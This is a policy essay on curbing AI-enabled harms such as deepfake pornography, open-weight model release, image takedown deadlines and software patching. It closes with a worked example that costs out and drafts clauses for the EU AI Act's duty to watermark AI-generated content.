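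Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other forums until that September. To estimate what would have happened without the vote and the closure, they combined figures from the forums' sections for other kinds of pornography. Activity involving fake images rose above this estimate on all three forums, and they found no sign that anyone was taking images down. On one forum the rise began before the House voted, so the vote can't explain all of it. The study is good evidence that passing a law doesn't deter anonymous posters, but it can't show the effect of enforcement because the Act's duties on platforms started only in May 2026.

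The objection wrongly treats everybody as either harmless or criminal. MrDeepfakes said it closed because a "critical service provider" had cut it off, and that provider may well have been a lawful company that a rule could reach. Some of the 990 harmless developers are also careless, and the tools they release can end up with the other ten.

An offender may later travel, or a payment may reveal his name, but prosecutors can then charge him only if his conduct was illegal when he acted. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) reported that federal prosecutors had found the Take It Down Act useful, though some of the cases raised serious questions.

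In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) agrees that police should enforce existing law but doubts that this will be enough. If criminals could use AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, police would have to deal with each one, while the agents' developer would have little obligation to prevent the next. Ball thinks it unjust for taxpayers to bear the whole cost.

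A legislature can still use the objection to test any proposed rule by asking whether the rule would reduce harm if every criminal ignored it. Some measures pass easily because they require nothing from the offender.

### Deciding what to release

A company that offers a model as an online service can add a filter overnight, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Ball notes that people with the weights can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply, and that the developer usually can't monitor what they do. If a law-abiding developer is careless in releasing a model, criminals can therefore still misuse it years later.

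This has happened with image models. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two model-sharing websites and found almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers examined about 2,000 variants in detail, and 96 percent targeted women. The variants were based on two families of open-weight models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and making one took little time on a good home computer.

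These figures count downloads, not images, and some users may have wanted harmless pictures of celebrities. But the descriptions of many variants suggested a sexual purpose, which the websites' terms forbade. The first Stable Diffusion developers may not have foreseen this in 2022. By the time Flux came out in August 2024, anyone could have checked how people had used Stable Diffusion. The number of variants grew faster after that.

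Keeping a model on the company's own servers isn't enough to prevent harm. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers requests publicly on the social network X, and around New Year 2026 it became notorious for undressing people in photos. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined about 50,000 conversations in which Grok had made an image, all from between 19 February and 27 March, after the scandal. They estimated that about 3 percent produced a sexualized image of a real person without consent. Private individuals made up almost a quarter of the targets. Many users asked for a series of small changes to clothing or pose. A filter that checks only for requests to undress someone could miss these.

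xAI could have changed Grok's filter for everyone at once, yet Fontana and colleagues found such images throughout the five weeks. Running a model as a service gives a company the means to stop misuse, but it may still need a legal duty to make it act. A service also keeps records that can help the police. Techdirt, a technology blog, reports that police have arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X itself reported them.

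Lawful users lose the benefits of open release if a developer keeps its model closed. Ball lists competition, open science and the spread of technology as benefits. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patients' records to another company. The hospital also keeps its model if the developer goes bankrupt or a government orders a service to close. Researchers can study the model's workings directly instead of asking for permission.

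These benefits should be weighed only against the marginal harm, which is the additional harm offenders can do because they have the model. If an equally good model is already available for download, withholding a second one prevents very little harm. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their marginal risks, but he thought this could change with more capable models.

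Because a developer can postpone a release but can't undo one, it may pay to wait for better tests. Suppose that open release would bring lawful users 40 million euros of benefits in its first year. There is a 10 percent chance that it would also add 500 million euros of harm that year, and six months of testing would settle whether it does:

| Decision | Expected result in the first year |
|---|---|
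| Release now | 40 − 0.1 × 500 = −10 million |
| Test for six months, then release only if safe | 0.9 × 20 = 18 million |
| Never release | 0 |

Testing first is the best choice here, but releasing now would be better if the possible harm were below 220 million. At 200 million, for example, releasing now would be worth 40 − 20 = 20 million, slightly more than waiting. The calculation assumes that the tests work and that nobody else releases a similar model in the meantime. Waiting also deprives lawful users of half a year of benefits, even if the model turns out to be safe.

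There is little evidence on how much such delays achieve. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, and said at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have worked, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, so criminals will probably get it eventually. A delay therefore helps mainly if potential victims use the time to prepare.

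### Removing harmful images quickly

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required websites and apps that host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. According to the FTC (2026), which enforces this part of the Act, the platform must also remove identical copies it knows about. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the penalty at up to $53,088 per violation. Because the duty falls on the platform, the image can be removed even if the person who posted it stays anonymous.

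Platforms can remove images quickly when the law gives them a reason. Fontana and colleagues describe a 2024 audit in which researchers reported sexual images on X. X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual within three weeks, but quickly removed images reported for copyright infringement. American copyright law already exposed platforms to lawsuits for ignoring copyright notices. The result is encouraging for the new Act, though nobody has yet published a similar audit of how platforms respond to it.

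How much a removal helps depends on its speed. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, simulated how illegal posts spread among about 10,000 accounts linked as on Twitter:

| Average time before removal | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Less than 9 hours | Spread falls by 95 to 100 percent |
| One day | Number of people who see illegal posts falls by about 60 percent |
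| More than 46 days | No real effect on how common illegal posts are |

They also calculated actual delays from records that platforms filed in the EU in 2024. The average was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook and 87 on Instagram. For intimate images on TikTok it was also 6 days. With a 6-day average, the share of posts still online after *t* days in the researchers' model is e^(−t/6), which is 72 percent after two days.

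The Act's 48-hour deadline starts only when somebody complains. Suppose a woman discovers a fake image five days after it appeared, and the platform removes it two days later. If the platform had acted twice as fast, the image would have been online for six days instead of seven. Most platforms told European authorities that they typically acted within a day of a notice, so Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay comes before anyone flags the post. Finding images sooner would often help more than a tighter deadline.

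Even quick removal can come too late for posts that spread through the news. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) studied Facebook around the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and found that, in normal times, half of the removed posts had disappeared within 21 hours, but millions of users had already seen them. Interest in a political post fades within days, but an employer may find a nude image years later by searching for a woman's name. Late removal therefore helps her more than these studies of spread can measure.

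Platforms can also block known images before anyone sees them. Hash-matching software turns an image into a short code and compares it with the codes of images already identified as illegal. In September, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In November it strengthened its rules on child sexual abuse material. *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*, from the IWF, a British charity that works to remove such material, says the new rules extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services.

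Once an image's code is on the list, matching can find copies without another complaint, so victims don't have to report the same picture again and again. But it can't recognize an image that nobody has reported, and an offender with an image model can make a new one in seconds.

Platforms pay for moderators and software, but people who post lawful material can be harmed too. Like a host threatened with a large fine, a platform will tend to remove anything doubtful. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, and it gives the person who posted them no formal way to object.

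People can abuse fast removal, for example by filing false copyright notices. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false notice that briefly removed a news story about a marketing firm. In an opinion article, *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth*, Butler (2026) accuses politicians of using such notices to remove critical news from search results. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common abuse is. Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms remove obvious cases at once and make doubtful posts less visible while they check them. For intimate images, it seems better to hide a doubtful picture completely until someone has reviewed it, because a few hours matter a great deal to the victim.

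### Protecting likely targets

Another way to limit harm is to make attacks fail. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, criminals used that flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and other health services. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected health organization was running Windows systems that were unpatched or too old for Microsoft to support. The attackers were out of reach, but the hospitals could have stopped the attack by installing the patch.

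Few organizations can fix every software flaw, so it matters which ones they fix first. Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found in 2019 that attackers had used only about one in twenty of the flaws published over the previous decade. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 unrepaired flaws and can fix 200 a month. If attackers will use 100 of them, fixing flaws in random order will remove about ten of those 100 in the first month. If the hospital instead starts with a list of flaws that attackers already use, and the list includes 80 of the 100, it can fix all 80 that month.

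The US government has published such a list since 2021, and federal agencies must fix the flaws on it by set deadlines. AI may let criminals exploit more flaws, and sooner after the flaws are published, so the one-in-twenty figure is probably out of date. Quick repairs would then be more valuable, but the lists would miss more of the flaws that criminals are exploiting.

Defenders can use AI too. In a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, finished in August 2025, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Models have improved a great deal since then. Ball describes the most advanced models as a preview of what many more people, including criminals, will soon have. If a developer finds that its new model is good at breaking into systems, it could therefore give the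 model first to the people who maintain important software, and release it more widely only after they have repaired the flaws it finds.

The difficulty is deciding who pays for repairs. Volunteers maintain much of the free software that large companies rely on, and each newly reported flaw adds to their unpaid work. Developers that profit from the models could supply repairs with the reports, or pay the volunteers. For commercial products, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix flaws throughout a support period, which puts the cost on the firms that can prevent flaws most cheaply. Hospitals would still have to install the repairs, and careless ones may not unless updates are automatic.

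Changing who bears the losses from a crime such as fraud can protect its targets. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom criminals trick into sending them money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the receiving bank share the cost, so both have a reason to question a suspicious payment, even if nobody finds the criminal who cloned a relative's voice to request it. Customers face minor payment delays and perhaps slightly higher charges.

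Under Ball's plan, AI developers that meet a private certifier's safety standards would get protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. This could persuade more developers to meet the standards. But a fraud victim who can't find the criminal would also lose the chance to sue the developer, so the plan would need another way to compensate her.

Advance protection is weakest against fake nude images. Through a free service called StopNCII, an adult can make a code from a private photo on her own device, and participating platforms then block copies of that photo. The code can't block a fake that somebody later makes from her holiday pictures. Removing every picture of herself from the internet would put the burden on the potential victim, and a teacher whose school publishes staff photos can't easily do it. For this harm, most of the burden has to fall on the companies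 that develop image models and the platforms where people share the results.

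## A worked example: one marking rule for three groups

A fake photo of a politician taking a bribe does less damage if a news site's software can recognize that an AI system made it. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers of generative AI to put a machine-readable mark in their systems' output. Careless actors, calculating evaders and out-of-reach offenders can all break this duty, so it is a good test of whether one rule can work for all three groups.

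### What the duty requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust to changes in the content, and compatible with other companies' tools, as far as is technically feasible and allowing for cost. Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly.

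The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists exemptions, including source code, very short outputs and standard editing. An app that brightens a photo is probably exempt, but one that adds a person to it is not.

Systems new to the market have had to comply since 2 August 2026. The July amendments gave providers of older systems until 2 December, so the duty now applies to both. National authorities handle most enforcement. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, with a lower cap for smaller firms.

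Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Under the code, most images, audio and video need both digitally signed metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound) and an invisible watermark (a pattern in the content itself). Text that people copy and paste can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

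Editing easily weakens text watermarks. The model favors certain words according to a secret key, and a detector looks for the resulting pattern. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, calculate how quickly editing weakens this pattern. In a typical design, each choice depends on the four tokens before it, so changing one token disturbs five positions. If an editor replaces one token in ten at random, 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the pattern survives. The evidence shrinks with the square of that share, so the detector needs almost three times as much text for the same confidence. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

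### Marks on 50 image generators

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 popular image generators before the duty began. They made at least two images with each system, one from a neutral prompt and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake. Then they read the documentation and any public code, inspected the metadata, and ran the available watermark detectors on the images.

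| Type of system | Systems | Marked at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| Company using its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App built on another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Model or demonstration on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App that doesn't disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 19 |

Nineteen of the 50 systems, or 38 percent, marked their images, but five of them marked only some. Twelve systems used metadata, which social media platforms often strip out when somebody uploads a picture. The researchers found both metadata and an invisible watermark in only one system, Google's Gemini.

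The audit can't show how many providers now break the law, because marking was not yet required at the time. Rijsbosch and colleagues may also have missed watermarks that no public tool detects. They chose systems that rank high in searches and download counts, so obscure ones are missing.

The pattern suggests a lot of carelessness. Nearly all the apps that named somebody else's model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both companies had watermarking tools, yet many of the apps' images had no watermark. Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* says that many firms that build on another company's model take on the marking duty without realizing it. But some of the apps may have left the watermark out on purpose, since customers often want pictures with no sign of AI.

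The 38 percent is probably out of date. According to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, the signatories include Black Forest Labs, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and about half of the 190 are small or young organizations.

### The calculation

These numbers are invented. Suppose the marking rule applies to 1,000 providers, and a careless provider's unmarked output does one unit of harm a year. An evader does three units, because more of its customers want to pass fakes off as real. An out-of-reach offender does 20, because it sells mostly to fraudsters.

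| Group | Providers | Share that comply | Violators | Harm per violator | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless actors | 700 | 30% | 490 | 1 | 490 |
| Calculating evaders | 250 | 40% | 150 | 3 | 450 |
| Out-of-reach offenders | 50 | 0% | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 31% | 690 | | 1,940 |

Careless actors are 71 percent of the violators but do a quarter of the harm, while out-of-reach offenders are 7 percent and do just over half of it.

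The regulator can take three measures. Harsher fines would raise compliance among evaders from 40 to 60 percent. Building marks into the software that most developers use would raise compliance among careless actors from 30 to 80 percent. Action by suppliers, such as app stores and payment firms, would cut the harm done by out-of-reach offenders by 40 percent.

| Measure | Harm saved if each out-of-reach offender does 20 units | Harm saved if each does 5 units |
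|---|---|---|
| Harsher fines | 150 | 150 |
| Marks built into common software | 350 | 350 |
| Supplier action | 400 | 100 |
| All three | 900 | 600 |
| Harm that remains | 1,040 | 590 |

If each offender does 20 units of harm, supplier action prevents the most harm. If each does 5 units, the total before any measure is 1,190, and supplier action prevents the least. Supplier action prevents more harm than fines only when each offender does more than 7.5 units, and more than built-in marks only when each does more than 17.5.

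The ranking also depends on the number of offenders. At 20 units each, supplier action saves 8 units per offender, so built-in marks would save more if there were 43 offenders instead of 50.

In the 20-unit case, a regulator that looked only at compliance rates would choose built-in marks, even though supplier action prevents the most harm. Built-in marks raise overall compliance from 31 to 66 percent, and fines raise it to 36 percent. Supplier action leaves it at 31 percent because the offenders who remain still don't mark anything.

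The calculation assumes that a mark is still there when somebody checks. If half of all marks disappear before then, fines save 75 units and built-in marks save 175. Supplier action still saves 400 or 100, because it closes services rather than marking their output. If a regulator can afford either fines or built-in marks but not both, built-in marks are better value only if they cost less than 2.3 times as much as fines.

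### The rule in plain clauses

A legislature that wanted to reach all three groups could write the marking rule like this:

1. Duty. A provider must mark all audio, images and video that its system generates for people in the EU with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Text longer than 200 tokens needs only a watermark. The marks must pass a test that the authority publishes. A provider may rely on marks that its model supplier adds, but it must check every month that they are present in its own output.
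2. Default. Anyone who supplies a generative model, or software for running one, must deliver it with marking switched on. A developer can switch marking off only by changing a named setting and giving a reason, which the software records.
3. Notice. If marks are missing, the authority sends the provider a notice that explains the duty, states the possible fine and links to a free checking tool. The provider has 14 days to add the marks, or up to 60 if it shows that it needs them.
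4. Fault. The authority may order any provider to add missing marks, whether or not the provider was at fault. It may fine a provider that misses the deadline. If a provider knew that marks were missing, or suspected it and avoided checking, the authority may fine it without giving it time to fix the problem first.
5. Escalation. A provider that misses the deadline pays a further penalty for each day until the marks appear. After 30 days, the authority may take the system off the market. After a year without a violation, the provider is entitled to a notice again.
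6. Supplier duty. When the authority names a service that ignores its orders or hides its operators, app stores, search engines, hosts and payment firms must stop serving it within 48 hours. The same applies to tools sold for removing marks. Suppliers are not liable for services that the authority hasn't named. A named service may appeal, and the authority must decide within five working days. Online platforms must keep the marks on content that users upload.
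7. Review date. Every year the authority tests a random sample of systems and publishes the results. Clause 6 expires on 2 December 2029 unless the legislature renews it.

The periods and dates are suggestions. Earlier sections give the reasons for the clauses:

| Clause | Group it mainly affects | Section with the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | All three | Writing the duty: who is covered and what state of mind counts |
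| Default | Careless actors | Making compliance the default for inattentive developers |
| Notice | Careless actors | Warnings, time to fix, and self-reporting |
| Fault | Calculating evaders | Working out what a penalty can and cannot deter |
| Escalation | Calculating evaders | Escalating against those who persist |
| Supplier duty | Out-of-reach offenders | Acting through suppliers when the offender is out of reach |
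| Review date | All three | Choosing whom to inspect and finding what is hidden |

Several clauses go further than current European law. The marking duty in Article 50(2) binds only providers of finished systems, and the code only encourages model suppliers to build in watermarking. Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that marking works best when it is built into the model, because few companies can develop advanced image models and those companies can enforce marking through their licenses. An app developer would then have to remove a mark instead of remembering to add one.

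The default clause would be hardest on volunteers who publish free models. On this point, the code requires them only to tell users, in the documentation, not to remove marks. Shared tools would make the stricter rule easier to follow. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies working with Google on transparency tools that include its watermark, SynthID.

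The duty clause includes a monthly check because marks often failed to pass from model to app in the audit. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the Commission's guidelines similarly let a provider rely on its supplier's marks if the provider can show that they work.

The published test fills a gap that *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) identifies. Article 50 doesn't require companies to use a common test or allow independent audits of their marks. Until recognized tests exist, the code lets signatories use their own, and an evader would choose an easy one.

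Sales pages may be the best evidence for the fault clause. In the audit, nine systems put a visible AI label on their images, and five of those let users remove it, some for a fee. The marking duty doesn't cover visible labels, but a provider that charged for removing invisible marks could hardly claim it hadn't known about them.

The daily penalty is for evaders whom the maximum fine is too small to deter. The European Union has given the Commission's AI Office a similar power, capped at 5 percent of average daily income or turnover for each day. At that limit, the firm in the earlier example, with a turnover of 20 million euros, would pay about 2,700 euros a day. It saves only about 1,100 a day (400,000 a year) by not complying, so it would lose money every day it continued. But the AI Office mainly supervises companies that make both the model and the system, and systems that are part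 of very large platforms. Most small apps answer to national authorities, which would need the same power.

The requirement that platforms keep marks is also new, since the code only encourages them to. Platforms have good reasons to delete some metadata, such as a photo's location, but they could delete that and keep the AI mark.

### What to measure first

The regulator should start by estimating how much harm each out-of-reach offender does, because that determines whether supplier action comes first or last. It only needs to know whether one offender does more than about 17 times as much harm as one careless provider, less than about 7 times as much, or something in between.

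Even that will be difficult, because nobody can tell from an unmarked image which system made it. The code's drafters thought that software for detecting unmarked AI images was not mature enough to meet the law's standards. The regulator could instead randomly sample fraud and fake-image cases that police have solved and count which tools the offenders used. Solved cases probably underrepresent the most careful criminals, so the result would be a low estimate.

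Next it should estimate the number of out-of-reach offenders. Two teams could search for unmarked generators separately, as a customer would, and compare their lists. If one team finds 30, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18, or 40. With 40 offenders at 20 units each, supplier action would save 320 units, less than the 350 from built-in marks. This method tends to underestimate the total, because a service that is hard for one team to find will probably be hard for the other to find.

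Compliance among the other two groups is easier to measure. Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their detection software, and testing 400 randomly chosen systems would give the overall compliance rate to within about 5 percentage points. Drawing the sample is harder because no complete register of these providers exists, but the regulator could build a list from app stores, search results and model-sharing websites. It would then have to sort the violators into careless actors and evaders by how they respond to notices.

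Officials also need to know how many marks survive normal use. They could post marked images on the main platforms, download them again, and count the marks that are left.

Finally, the regulator should check whether built-in marks raise compliance among careless actors from 30 to 80 percent. It could ask one software supplier to turn on marking a few months before the others, then compare the apps built on each supplier's software. It needn't wait for the other figures, because built-in marks save 350 units whether an out-of-reach offender does 20 units of harm or five.
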